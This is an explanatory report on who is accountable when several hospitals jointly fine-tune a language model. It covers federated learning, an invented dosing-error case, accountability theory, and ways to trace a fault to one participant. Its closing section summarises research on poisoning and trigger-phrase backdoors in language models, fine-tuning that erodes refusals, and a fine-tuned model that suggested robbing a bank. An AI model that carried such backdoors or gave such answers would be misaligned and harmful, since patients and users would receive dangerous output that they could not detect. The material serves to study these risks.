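# Who is accountable for the behaviour of a model that many institutions fine-tune together

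## How several institutions fine-tune one model together

Joint fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model by two or more legally separate institutions. Hospitals are the leading example. One hospital contributes patient records, another computing power, another the time of specialists who correct the model's answers, and all of them use the result. Privacy law or the technical design usually prevents each participant from fully inspecting what the others contributed. So when the model gives a dangerous answer, it may be unclear who had a duty to prevent it, who answers to the regulator and who pays the injured patient. These legal questions depend on the technical facts of who held the records, who wrote the training code, who combined the contributions and who released the finished model.

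### Base models and fine-tuning

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, that are used together to predict the text that follows a given passage. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to improve the predictions. A company or research body, called the base-model supplier, first trains a base model on a very large amount of general text, at great expense, and then licenses or publishes it. Fine-tuning continues the training on a far smaller set of examples from one field, such as hospital notes paired with correct summaries. This adapts the model to the new task while preserving most of what it could already do.

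Changing every parameter of a large model takes a lot of computing power, so many projects train an adapter instead. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the base model's tables of numbers unchanged and adds a correction to some of them, written as the product of two thin tables. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, whereas a correction built from a 4,096-by-8 table and an 8-by-4,096 table needs only 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models of eight billion parameters this way across several sets of clinical notes, and cut the data that each site had to send by 98.5% compared with sending the whole model. An adapter also keeps the supplier's work and the hospitals' work separate, at least as files, because the correction is stored apart from the base model.

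### Why hospitals pool their effort

A single hospital can fine-tune a model by itself, and most medical language models are made this way. Such a model can perform worse elsewhere because hospitals differ in whom they treat, what they prescribe and how their staff write notes. Li and colleagues cite a model for predicting hospital admissions that lost more than 20% of its accuracy on patients from outside the hospital that tuned it.

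The other problem is how few patients each institution sees. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the United States had over two million new cancer cases in 2025, but even California, the state with the most, saw only about a tenth of them. For a rare disease, no single hospital may see enough patients to train a useful model. Copying everyone's records into one place would solve this in principle, but it requires a long series of data-sharing agreements under privacy law, leaves one party to pay for all the storage and computing, and gives thieves a single target.

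In a test of joint fine-tuning with two sites, Li and colleagues scored models on linking related items in clinical notes, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed items and false ones. On one of the two test sets, models tuned at a single site averaged 0.648, and a jointly tuned model reached 0.860. On the simpler task of finding the items, the joint model scored 0.850, against 0.856 for a model trained on all the notes pooled together. The sites were existing research datasets, however, so the experiment gives little evidence about the difficulties real hospitals have in working together. Ellrott and colleagues also warn that if each hospital has seen a rare event only once or twice, federated training cannot gather those cases into one larger set, and accuracy may not rise as more hospitals join.

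### Pooled data in one secure environment

In the oldest arrangement, participants send copies of their records, with names removed, to one custodian, who keeps them in a locked computing environment. Approved researchers bring their code in, train the model there and take out only what the custodian clears.

Foresight, an English project to predict patients' future health, worked this way. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, researchers at University College London and King's College London trained the model on records of about 57 million people, covering November 2018 to December 2023. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but had no access to the records or the model. The model had to stay inside the environment. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reported that the project used Llama 2, which Meta had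 published openly.

Pooling lets the custodian see everything, which helps when something goes wrong, but the contributors give up their own control. In June 2025 NHS England paused Foresight after a joint committee of two doctors' bodies complained that nobody had told it that family doctors' data, which the health service had collected for COVID-19 research, was being used for training. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported the complaint. The project was still on hold that July.

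Epic, a US maker of electronic-records software, runs a commercial version built on a central database named Cosmos. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) reports that 310 healthcare organisations in four countries contributed to Cosmos as of August 2025. Each organisation sends in a limited data set, a category defined in US health-privacy law, and a governing council advises Epic. Epic has trained a family of models, Curiosity, on these records, which cover more than 300 million patients. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at participating organisations have been able to use the models since February 2026. The Curiosity models are base models trained from scratch, so they are not a case of joint fine-tuning, but anyone who fine-tunes one will start from a model trained on the records of hundreds of organisations.

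### Federated learning

In federated learning, participants train a joint model by exchanging parameters, without moving their records. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore et al., 2016) proposed the method for mobile phones, and hospitals later adopted it with fewer participants that each hold far more data. In each round of training, a coordinator, which may be one of the hospitals or an outside company, sends every participant the current parameters. Each participant trains the model on its own records and sends back the changes to the parameters, called its training update. The coordinator averages the updates into a new joint model and sends that out to begin the next round. Training ends when the model stops improving or the participants reach a limit they set beforehand.

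The standard way to average gives each participant a weight in proportion to its number of records:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ stands for the parameters that participant $k$ arrives at after training on its own records in round $t+1$, $n_k$ for the number of those records, $n$ for the total across all $K$ participants, and $w_{t+1}$ for the new joint model. Take five invented hospitals, A to E, with 40,000, 25,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 10,000 records. The total is 100,000, so each parameter of the new joint model is

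$$w = 0.40\,w_A + 0.25\,w_B + 0.10\,w_C + 0.15\,w_D + 0.10\,w_E$$

Hospital C has a weight of 10%, but its records can do more harm than that figure suggests because their effect accumulates over the rounds. Suppose one parameter matters only for a drug that hospital C alone prescribes. It starts at 0, C's training sets it to 1 in every round, and the other four hospitals, which have no records of the drug, leave it unchanged. The joint value is 0.10 after one round and 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.10, or 0.19, after two. After $t$ rounds it is $1 - 0.9^t$, which is 0.65 after ten rounds and exceeds 0.90 after twenty-two. This is an extreme case, since real parameters serve many purposes and other hospitals would disturb this one. Still, C's influence on a given drug depends mostly on whether any other hospital has good records of it.

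Averaging also depends on a common starting point. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small models to recognise handwritten digits, each on a different set of 600 examples, and averaged their parameters. The averaged model performed better than both originals when they had the same random starting parameters, but performed badly when they had different ones. Participants in a federated network therefore all begin with the same version of a base model, and any fault in that model reaches all of them.

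An institution that keeps its records at home may still expose them, because its model update can reveal what they contain. For example, if a parameter changes only when a certain word occurs in the training text, anyone who reads the update can tell that the word was there. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to hide the individual updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a practical way to do this. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. A single masked update looks like noise, but the masks cancel when the coordinator adds all the updates together, so it gets the correct total without seeing any one contribution. (The full protocol has further steps for participants that drop out midway.) Bonawitz and colleagues designed the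 protocol to protect against a prying or dishonest coordinator and assumed that participants behave honestly, so it does not check whether an update is any good.

Participants in a network can in principle exchange updates directly, without a coordinator. Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues (2025), in *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics*, knew of no application in their field that works this way.

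### Parts trained separately and combined later

Federated learning requires all participants to train in synchronized rounds. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities released in July 2025, removes that requirement. It is a mixture of experts, a model in which a router picks which of several interchangeable blocks will process each piece of text.

In *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), every data owner receives the same public model and freezes it. The owner then trains one new block alongside the frozen model on its own closed data, together with a short list of numbers that marks the kind of text the block suits. Because every block is trained alongside the same frozen model, the blocks fit together later even though their owners never exchanged anything. Whoever assembles the final model places the blocks side by side and joins the lists into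 one router. This requires no further training, though lightly adjusting the router on public data can help. An owner that wants to leave can have its block removed, which also removes the influence of its data.

Across 31 tests, the combined model improved on the public one by an average of 41% in relative terms, and did 10.1% better than earlier ways of merging models. But the seven "closed" datasets were made up of material such as news, computer code and Reddit posts, partly stand-ins for data that an owner would lock away, and none came from a hospital. It is not yet known whether blocks from five hospitals, all trained on rather similar notes, would combine as well. The right to leave also works in practice only if every party that runs a copy of the model removes the block.

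The arrangements differ most in who controls what:

| Arrangement | Records | Training code | Combination | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | The custodian, once participants have sent copies | Researchers whom the custodian admits, or the custodian itself | No separate step, since one training run uses all the records | The custodian |
| Federated learning | Each participant | Usually the coordinator, though the code runs on participants' machines | The coordinator | The coordinator, within whatever the participants agreed |
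| Separately trained parts | Each participant | A shared method that each participant runs when it likes | Whoever assembles the parts | Whoever assembles the parts, subject to later withdrawals |

Real projects are often vaguer than this. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* (Mir, Abbas and Lee, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of federated learning in health that dealt with ethics in some way. Only 16 explicitly discussed how the participants would govern the project.

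### Networks at work in 2025 and 2026

The closest real counterpart to joint fine-tuning of a language model is FLAIMME, a consortium led by the US National Cancer Institute. The institute's *Federated Foundational Models* (2026) introduces it as a way for cancer centres to share advanced models. In 2026 the institute is paying four centres, in Florida, North Carolina, South Carolina and Texas, to tune LoRA adapters for MedGemma, Google's openly available medical model, and to combine them across sites. The aim is to match cancer patients with clinical trials. The institute's *Federated Learning* describes a member agreement that the institute and the sites have been working on and bylaws that are still in progress, so the technical work began before the rules were complete.

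The Cancer AI Alliance is further along, though its work is broader than language models. Its members are Fred Hutch Cancer Center, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins, with Fred Hutch as coordinating centre, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Joins Cancer AI Alliance* (2024). The alliance has started eight projects on records of more than a million patients, by Dana-Farber's count. One aims to predict which patients with cancer in their bones need early radiation. According to Fred Hutch (2026), a researcher there will settle on a design using local data, then send the model to the other centres. Each will train it on about 70% of its own records, a central location will merge the results, and the centres will test the merged model on the remaining 30%. Because one participant's researcher designs the model, the roles of coordinator and participant are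 harder to separate. Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and others provide money and technical support.

European institutions have been more ambitious with language models and have had more difficulty. Between 2022 and 2025, nine institutions in Finland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Estonia set out to train clinical language models that would find medical implants and harmful drug reactions in patients' notes. *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* (Peltonen and Chomutare, 2026), written by members of the project, reports limited progress. Firewall settings alone took weeks. Clinicians, computer scientists and lawyers could not agree on what "data quality" meant, and the lawyers regarded the network as a way of distributing liability. The project's members spent months on a common model and a code of conduct because the institutions wanted formal rules for managing risk.

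The EU-funded project DataTools4Heart, whose scientific lead is at the University of Barcelona, brings together eight hospitals that work in seven languages (European Society of Cardiology, 2025). Its plans include adapting seven language models to cardiology using the hospitals' own records, according to MaDgIK, a research group at the University of Athens.

The contributions are different in PARTAGES, a French project with 32 partners, including 20 healthcare institutions. More than a hundred junior doctors have written reports about fictional patients, and Health Data Hub, the public body in charge, plans to use these to train specialised models. Each hospital will evaluate the models on real records on its own premises. Health Data Hub (2026) published 6,000 of the reports in March and expects the specialised models in 2027. If one of those models turns out to be dangerous, the fault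 may lie in a doctor's invented example, which can't be checked against a patient record.

Older projects showed that the method works. According to figures collected by Malpetti and colleagues, EXAM, on the course of COVID-19, and FeTS, on outlining rare tumours in scans, improved on single-institution models by 15% to 38% on various measures. Everyday clinical use is still uncommon. Peltonen and Chomutare cite a review in which only 5.2% of 612 healthcare studies involved a real clinical application.

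### The example of the five hospitals

Public cases of harm from such a model are hard to find, so this report uses an invented one. Five legally separate hospitals, A to E, want a model that reads a patient's notes and drafts a medication list for a doctor to check. They hire an outside company as coordinator. The hospitals start with a base model licensed from its supplier and fine-tune it by federated learning, with the numbers of records and the weights given above. They use secure aggregation, so the company sees only the combined update in each round. The company then distributes the finished model to all five hospitals.

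Hospital C's records mix up milligrams and micrograms, a thousandfold difference, for one drug that doctors give to children. The other hospitals, the company and the base-model supplier have never seen these records. Some time after the release, the model drafts a medication list for a child at hospital E and puts the dose of that drug in the wrong unit. The doctor on duty reads the draft and accepts it. The child receives the wrong dose and is harmed.

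## What it means to be accountable for a model's behaviour

The parents of the child at hospital E will want to know who is responsible. They may be asking who caused the wrong dose, who deserves blame for it, whose job it was to prevent it, or who has to pay. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. It is distinct from these four kinds of responsibility, and it can fall on an institution that did nothing wrong.

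### Actor and forum

This report takes its definition of accountability from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of how to hold European public bodies to account. An accountable person or organisation (the "actor") has to explain and justify its conduct to a "forum", such as a court, a regulator or a professional tribunal. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

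Suppose hospital E publishes a full description of how the network trained the model. For Bovens this is only transparency, which may help a forum but gives nobody in particular the power to question the hospital. If the health inspectorate can demand the training records and order the hospital to stop using the model, the hospital is accountable to the inspectorate even if that order never comes, because the possibility of consequences is enough. The consequences may also come from another body, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and parliament acts on it.

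One actor usually faces several forums, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A disciplinary tribunal could examine whether the doctor at hospital E met professional standards, a court could hear the parents' claim, and a data protection authority could ask what hospital C did with its records. Each forum applies its own criteria, so an institution can satisfy one but not another. The model itself cannot appear before any of them. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" because it draws attention away from the people who develop, own and operate the software.

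### Cause, blame, role, regulation and payment

In the five-hospital case, hospital C's records stand out as the cause, because the model would probably not have drafted that dose without their mixed-up units. It is less clear whether C deserves blame. Cooper and colleagues, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, tie blame to causing harm through a faulty action. If a software conversion scrambled the units years ago and nobody at C had reason to notice, C caused the harm but is not to blame for it. The blame may then belong to the doctor at hospital E, who accepted a thousandfold error.

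A role carries duties even when nothing is going wrong. If the outside company agreed to test each combined model before release, it had that duty regardless of what C's records contained. A statute may place a regulatory duty on whoever puts the model into service under its own name, including a body that never handled a patient record. Hospital E may be liable, since employers commonly have to pay for their staff's negligence. E's chief executive, who may never have heard of the drug, could be the one who has to explain the events to the health ministry. As Cooper and colleagues point out, a forum may call an actor to account because of the actor's money, ability to explain or place in a hierarchy.

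People often confuse these ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns in particular against treating responsibility as only a question of who must compensate the victim.

### The problem of many hands

So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named this the problem of many hands. He rejected the two usual solutions, holding either the person at the top or the whole group responsible, because he thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each official by what they caused and whether they acted freely and knowingly, and to examine the excuses officials offer on each point.

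Bovens lists four ways in which a forum can deal with many hands, and each is hard to apply to joint fine-tuning. The forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, so that it need not work out which employee did what. That works for a hospital that fine-tunes alone, but the network is five hospitals and a company, not a single organisation. The forum can hold the top of the chain of command accountable, but nobody heads the network. It can pick any member to answer for the whole group, which would make hospital B answer for records that it had no right to see. Or it can judge each member by its own contribution. Bovens considers this the fairest approach, but it requires evidence of who contributed what, and secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the coordinator.

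In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, describe how her essay found it at four levels: no one person in a software company makes all the decisions, separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and a fault may lie in the hardware. Nissenbaum identified three further barriers to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

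Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning makes these barriers higher. A base model is already the work of many people, and fine-tuning adds more who never met them. Statistical error also makes the old excuse about bugs more plausible. If a skin-cancer detector is expected to be right 94% of the time, its developers can attribute any single misdiagnosis to the expected 6%. The fault in hospital C's records could be dismissed in the same way, because a model that drafts 94% of all doses correctly would meet that standard even if it got one children's drug wrong every time.

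Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, extended the problem to firms that build on one another's services. Typically no firm controls the whole chain. Each can see the firms it deals with, and perhaps the firms those deal with, but little beyond them. The paper calls this limit the accountability horizon. A sound risk assessment requires knowing both how developers built the system and how customers use it, and often nobody knows both. With language models, according to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation in the chain can also add its own standing instructions to the model, often without being able to see the others'.

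*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk may arise only when several firms' technologies interact, and proposes dividing responsibility according to contribution, knowledge, control and the capacity to prevent harm. In the five-hospital case, different parties meet different criteria. Hospital C contributed the error, the company had most control over the training, the doctor at hospital E had the last chance to prevent the harm, and perhaps nobody had the relevant knowledge.

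The five hospitals know each other by name, hired the company together and agreed to a design that hides their contributions from one another. This is an important difference from the supply chains that Cobbe and colleagues describe, where a firm may not know that the others exist.

### The argument that nobody is accountable

A sceptic can turn the many-hands problem into an argument:

1. An institution is accountable for a harm only if it controlled what caused the harm and knew, or could have known, that harm might follow.
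2. No participant controls or knows the whole joint model.
3. So nobody is accountable for what the joint model does.

Philosophers discuss this conclusion under the name "responsibility gap". *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines such a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign and the larger amount that people strongly feel somebody ought to bear. It includes a case, published by Andreas Matthias in 2004, of a system that learns to recognise lung cancer in biopsy images. The system's makers took great care to keep it from missing a cancer but less care to prevent false alarms, which can cause a healthy patient great expense and distress.

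The sceptic's second premise is about control over the whole model, but accountability for the child's dose would require control over what caused that dose. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, recommends describing the failure more narrowly. Perhaps nobody caused all the environmental harm of an oil spill, but somebody skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. In the hospital network, somebody at C could have checked the units before training, somebody at the company could have tested children's doses, and the doctor could have looked again. Ignorance of the exact mistake does not excuse them either. Thompson argues that competent officials should anticipate common patterns of fault, and confusing milligrams with micrograms is a familiar one.

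The sceptic can answer that these lapses are small compared with the injury. Thompson concedes a similar point, that even after everyone has received a fair share of blame, the harm may exceed the sum of what the individuals did.

The hospitals' ignorance was also, at least in part, their own choice. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* proposes that where nobody seems responsible, responsibility should depend on "prerequisite control" and on who expected to benefit. All five hospitals chose to join and expected to gain from the result. They had a good reason to accept secrecy, which protected patients' privacy and meant that hospital E could not read C's records. Yet doctors received the dosing tool before anyone had compared its drafts with published dose ranges, a check that requires no access to C's records. Where no adequate test exists, the hospitals can decline to release the model, though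 patients it would have helped then go without that help.

**Duties that come with a role.** Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) rejects the premise that responsibility requires control and knowledge. It starts from Bernard Williams's story of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would find the driver callous if he told the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm, even if they were not at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. Their answer may be only an assurance that they took every care, but the victim's family has a right to it.

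Kiener also considers two assassins who each fire one of the two bullets needed to kill someone. Each must answer for the whole death, although the size of a contribution may affect how strong the duty to answer is. So hospital C cannot cite its 10% weight to answer for only a tenth of the injury. Hospital B, however, may have contributed nothing to the error if its records never mentioned the drug. It would then have to answer only for any part it played in releasing the model.

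On this view, AI produces so many responsible parties that it is impractical to call them all to account, yet unjust to single out a few. The problem seems manageable with five hospitals, a company, a base-model supplier and one doctor. It would be much harder with the 310 organisations that contribute to Epic's Cosmos database.

The sceptic can reply that an explanation without blame does not supply what was missing. Kiener answers that once people reliably answer to those they have harmed, the sceptic must show why blame is needed as well, and that questioning may still uncover fault. The sceptic's stronger reply is that a duty is pointless if the party that holds it cannot carry it out. Cobbe and colleagues made this complaint about the proposed EU AI Act, which could have made customers responsible for training requirements that only the developer could meet, and so tempted customers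 to promise compliance they could not assure. This is a good reason not to make hospital E answer for the quality of C's records, but it does not excuse E from checking doses.

Some legal rules impose liability without fault, requiring payment even from a party that took every care. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, the many-hands problem has already led people to argue for such rules for algorithmic systems. The sceptic can accept all of these arguments, because a duty to pay does not show that the payer has any conduct to justify.

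**The group.** Even if no single participant were accountable, the network as a whole might be. Da Silva describes a voting puzzle, discussed by the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a committee reaches a decision that every one of its members would oppose. A version of it could happen in the hospital network. Suppose the hospitals agree to release the model if a majority answers yes to each of three questions:

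| Hospital | Are the records clean? | Are the tests adequate? | Are the doctors trained? | Own view of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | For |
| E | Yes | Yes | Yes | For |
| Total | Yes, 4 to 1 | Yes, 4 to 1 | Yes, 4 to 1 | Against, 3 to 2 |

The network releases the model although three of the five hospitals think it is not ready, and A, B and C can each point to a vote that shows their doubts. Pettit holds that a group is sometimes responsible when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, consider that conclusion too quick. The three doubters accepted the voting rule, and they remain answerable if they use the model on their own patients. Thompson adds that if only the group is responsible, its members are either all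 equally to blame or all excused, and that individuals will have to carry out the reforms anyway.

Thompson proposes naming overseers in advance to watch for defects in how the organisation works and get them corrected. If they neglect that job, everyone knows whom to blame, however many people contributed to the failure. This comes too late for the child at hospital E. But if nobody assigns such duties, blame tends to fall on the person nearest the accident, here the doctor. The scholar Elish calls that position the "moral crumple zone". An August 2026 article on AIhub discusses the term and adds that the same people quietly correct the system's mistakes every day, while the AI gets the credit for being reliable.

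Accountability in Bovens's sense requires an obligation to answer and a forum with power over the actor. A law or a contract can create both, so someone can be accountable for a model's behaviour even if nobody is to blame for it. The sceptic is probably right that some of the blame people want to assign may belong to nobody, but this doesn't rule out accountability.

### Three legal questions

Courts and regulators do not need to find one party that is responsible in every sense. They can ask three questions separately.

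The question of who had to prevent the harm concerns duties that existed before the child received the dose, such as checking units, testing the model and reviewing its drafts. The sceptic's points about control and knowledge matter most here, because giving someone a duty they cannot carry out protects nobody.

To hold someone accountable for a model, a regulator needs an identifiable body that it can order to produce documents, correct the model or withdraw it. Legislators can designate that body beforehand, even if it contributed little to the model.

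The parents need someone who can pay for the loss before the institutions settle their shares. That may be hospital E, which could then try to recover money from C or the company.

Answering one question may not answer the others. For example, a fine on the company gives the parents nothing, and a payment from hospital E's insurer does not correct the units in hospital C's records.

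## Whether a behaviour can be traced to one participant

Before a regulator can order hospital C to correct its records, someone has to trace the wrong dose to that hospital. The drafted medication list does not show which hospital's records led to the dose, because the joint model is a single set of averaged parameters. How much investigators can learn depends on what the network kept during training and on how specific the fault is.

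### Training logs

The easiest evidence to collect is a log. Each hospital signs every training update with a private cryptographic key, and the coordinator stores the update with its date, round and starting model version. If anyone later alters the file, the signature no longer matches. The log needs little storage. A model of eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and with the 98.5% saving that Li and colleagues achieved, one update needs about 240 megabytes. Five hospitals would need roughly 26 gigabytes for twenty-two rounds.

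The log records who sent which update, but a hospital can sign an update even if the records behind it are wrong. *Federated Learning and AI Regulation in the European Union* (Woisetschläger, Mertel and colleagues, 2024) points out that a coordinator can tell participants how to prepare their data, but each participant can add its own steps that the coordinator cannot inspect. Some researchers have proposed recording these steps on a blockchain, but tampering with the data itself remains an open problem.

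Part of the evidence therefore has to stay at the hospitals. If C keeps a dated copy of the records it trained on, an inspector can check the units there, provided the law or an audit clause gives access. A fault as specific as this one may need little tracing beyond each hospital searching its own records for one drug, since C would then find the mix-up.

### Training again without one hospital

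Finding the mix-up at C does not prove that it caused the wrong dose. The base model may already have confused the units, or another hospital may have made the same mistake. The direct test is to train the model again without C and count the wrong doses. This takes many test cases, because chance affects the count. If a model gets 12 doses in 1,000 wrong on average, a single test of 1,000 drafts will typically show about 9 to 15 wrong doses. Training also involves random choices, so two runs on the same data can produce slightly different models.

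Even a perfect measurement of what changes when one hospital is removed can mislead if two hospitals cause an error together. Suppose a smaller network of hospitals A, C and D has a joint model that drafts 12 wrong doses of the children's drug per 1,000. C and D both keep correct records, but C writes the usual dose as 50 micrograms and D writes it as 0.05 milligrams. A model that learns from only one of them gets the dose right. A model that learns from both sometimes combines C's number with D's unit and drafts 50 milligrams. Removing either hospital removes all 12 errors.

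Suppose instead that C and D bought the same records software, with the same faulty conversion, and that either hospital's records are enough to teach the model the mistake. Removing C or D alone changes nothing, because the other hospital's records still produce all 12 errors.

If investigators add up what each removal achieves, they get 24 errors in one case and none in the other, though the model makes 12 in both. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation, always adds up to the right total. It imagines the hospitals joining one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each hospital the average amount by which the harm rises when it joins:

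$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the share of hospital $i$, $N$ is the set of all $n$ hospitals, $S$ is any group that does not include $i$, $|S|$ is the number of hospitals in that group, and $v(S)$ is the number of wrong doses per 1,000 from a model that the group trains. The fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three hospitals there are six orders, and the base model alone makes no such errors:

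| Order of joining | Errors C adds if both C and D are needed | Errors C adds if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, D | 0 | 12 |
| A, D, C | 12 | 0 |
| C, A, D | 0 | 12 |
| C, D, A | 0 | 12 |
| D, A, C | 12 | 0 |
| D, C, A | 12 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 6 |

D's share is also 6 in both cases, and A's is 0 because it never adds an error.

This causes problems for any legal test of the form "would it have happened without you?" When both hospitals are needed to produce the mistake, each counts as a cause of all the harm, although both kept correct records. When either is enough, each can truthfully say that the child would have received the wrong dose anyway, so the test clears the only two hospitals that taught the model the mistake. Whoever applies the test should also ask what would have happened without C and D together. Legal presumptions that make proof easier may help the injured patient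 here, but they do not change the result of the experiment.

The Shapley shares avoid both results, but they are 6 and 6 in both cases, even though the cases need different repairs. In the first, one hospital can fix the problem by changing how it writes the dose, while in the second both have to correct their records. The shares also don't measure fault. They are better suited to splitting a bill among parties that are already liable than to deciding who is liable.

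They also take a lot of computation. The formula needs an error rate for every possible group, and there are 8 groups for three hospitals and 32 for five. For the 310 organisations behind Epic's Cosmos database, the number of groups has 94 digits, so at that scale the shares have to be estimated from a sample.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions and related methods are meant to avoid the extra training runs by estimating, from the model's parameters, how an answer would change if a particular training record had counted for slightly less. These methods require the record itself. Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* that this requirement conflicts with federated learning, whose purpose is to stop outsiders from working out what the records contain. They call the result "federation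 opacity", which adds to the familiar difficulty of explaining how a model reaches its answers.

An answer may still be traceable to a hospital, if not to a record. *ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that averaging is linear. Before the final non-linear step at each artificial neuron, the joint model's output is the weighted sum of the outputs that the same neuron would produce in each participant's own version, given the same input. *ProToken* calculates these separate outputs in the later layers, gives more weight to the neurons that most affect the word being written, and adds up each participant's score over the whole answer.

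To test the method on answers of known origin, the researchers gave two of six participants training examples in which an unusual phrase led to a fixed refusal, then traced the refusals. On average the method picked one of those two participants 98.62% of the time, with results ranging from 40% to 100%. With 55 participants, 25 of which had the planted examples, it was right 92% of the time on one model and 95% on another. The calculation took between one and two seconds per answer.

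A wrong unit would be harder to trace than a planted refusal. The largest model in the test had only one billion parameters. Gill and colleagues also acknowledge that outside such a test, it is hard to tell whether an answer came from a participant or from the base model. Repeated averaging may also blur the differences between hospitals. In the earlier example of hospital C's drug, the joint value eventually reaches 0.90, and in the next round A's version holds 0.90 while C's holds 1. The updates from the first few rounds would show the difference more clearly, if they are still in the log. However, ProToken's accuracy held up over ten rounds.

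### How far a small or innocent contribution can reach

A wrong unit is also comparatively easy to look for, because the error in the records resembles the error in the output. Investigators cannot assume that other errors in the records will resemble the behaviour they cause.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the text in a popular training dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to pass on medical errors, yet they did as well as clean models on the benchmarks that researchers routinely use for medical language models. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers rose by 4.8%, which is a modest effect for such a tiny change. The dataset was general text of the kind that base models learn from, so a fault like this would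 come from the base-model supplier, not a hospital.

Whether a model learns a hidden behaviour seems to depend more on the number of bad examples than on their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents designed to teach a behaviour triggered by a certain phrase. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred were too few. When the team fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many bad examples were needed.

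These were deliberate attacks on pooled data, and averaging across hospitals might weaken them. But the name of a rare drug could work much like the hidden phrase, since the model would behave normally until a doctor prescribed the drug. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical hospital network in which an insider adds about 250 corrupted images to a million. The model begins to miss lung cancers in certain groups of patients, and because the pattern looks like a known health inequality, nobody finds the cause for years. A log that the network deletes after twelve months would not help in such a case.

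Harmless training data can also make a model less safe. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models that had refused every harmful request in a test, using 100 ordinary examples of instructions and answers. One model then complied with 83% of the harmful requests. When the researchers chose the examples that conflicted least with its safety training, it complied with 54%, and every model in that comparison complied with more than 52%. The researchers adjusted all the parameters, so the results may not apply to adapters. *FedDetox* (2026) describes a similar risk in federated training, where emotional but genuine everyday emails can weaken a model's refusals.

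Filters for toxic text tend to miss such examples because there is nothing toxic in them. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) instead scores each example by how far it moves the parameters in a dangerous direction during training. A hospital could in principle run this check on its own records without showing them to anyone.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects after being fine-tuned on wrong answers to 6,000 questions in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Someone investigating that suggestion would have no reason to search the training data for cars. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones, and correct answers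 had none.

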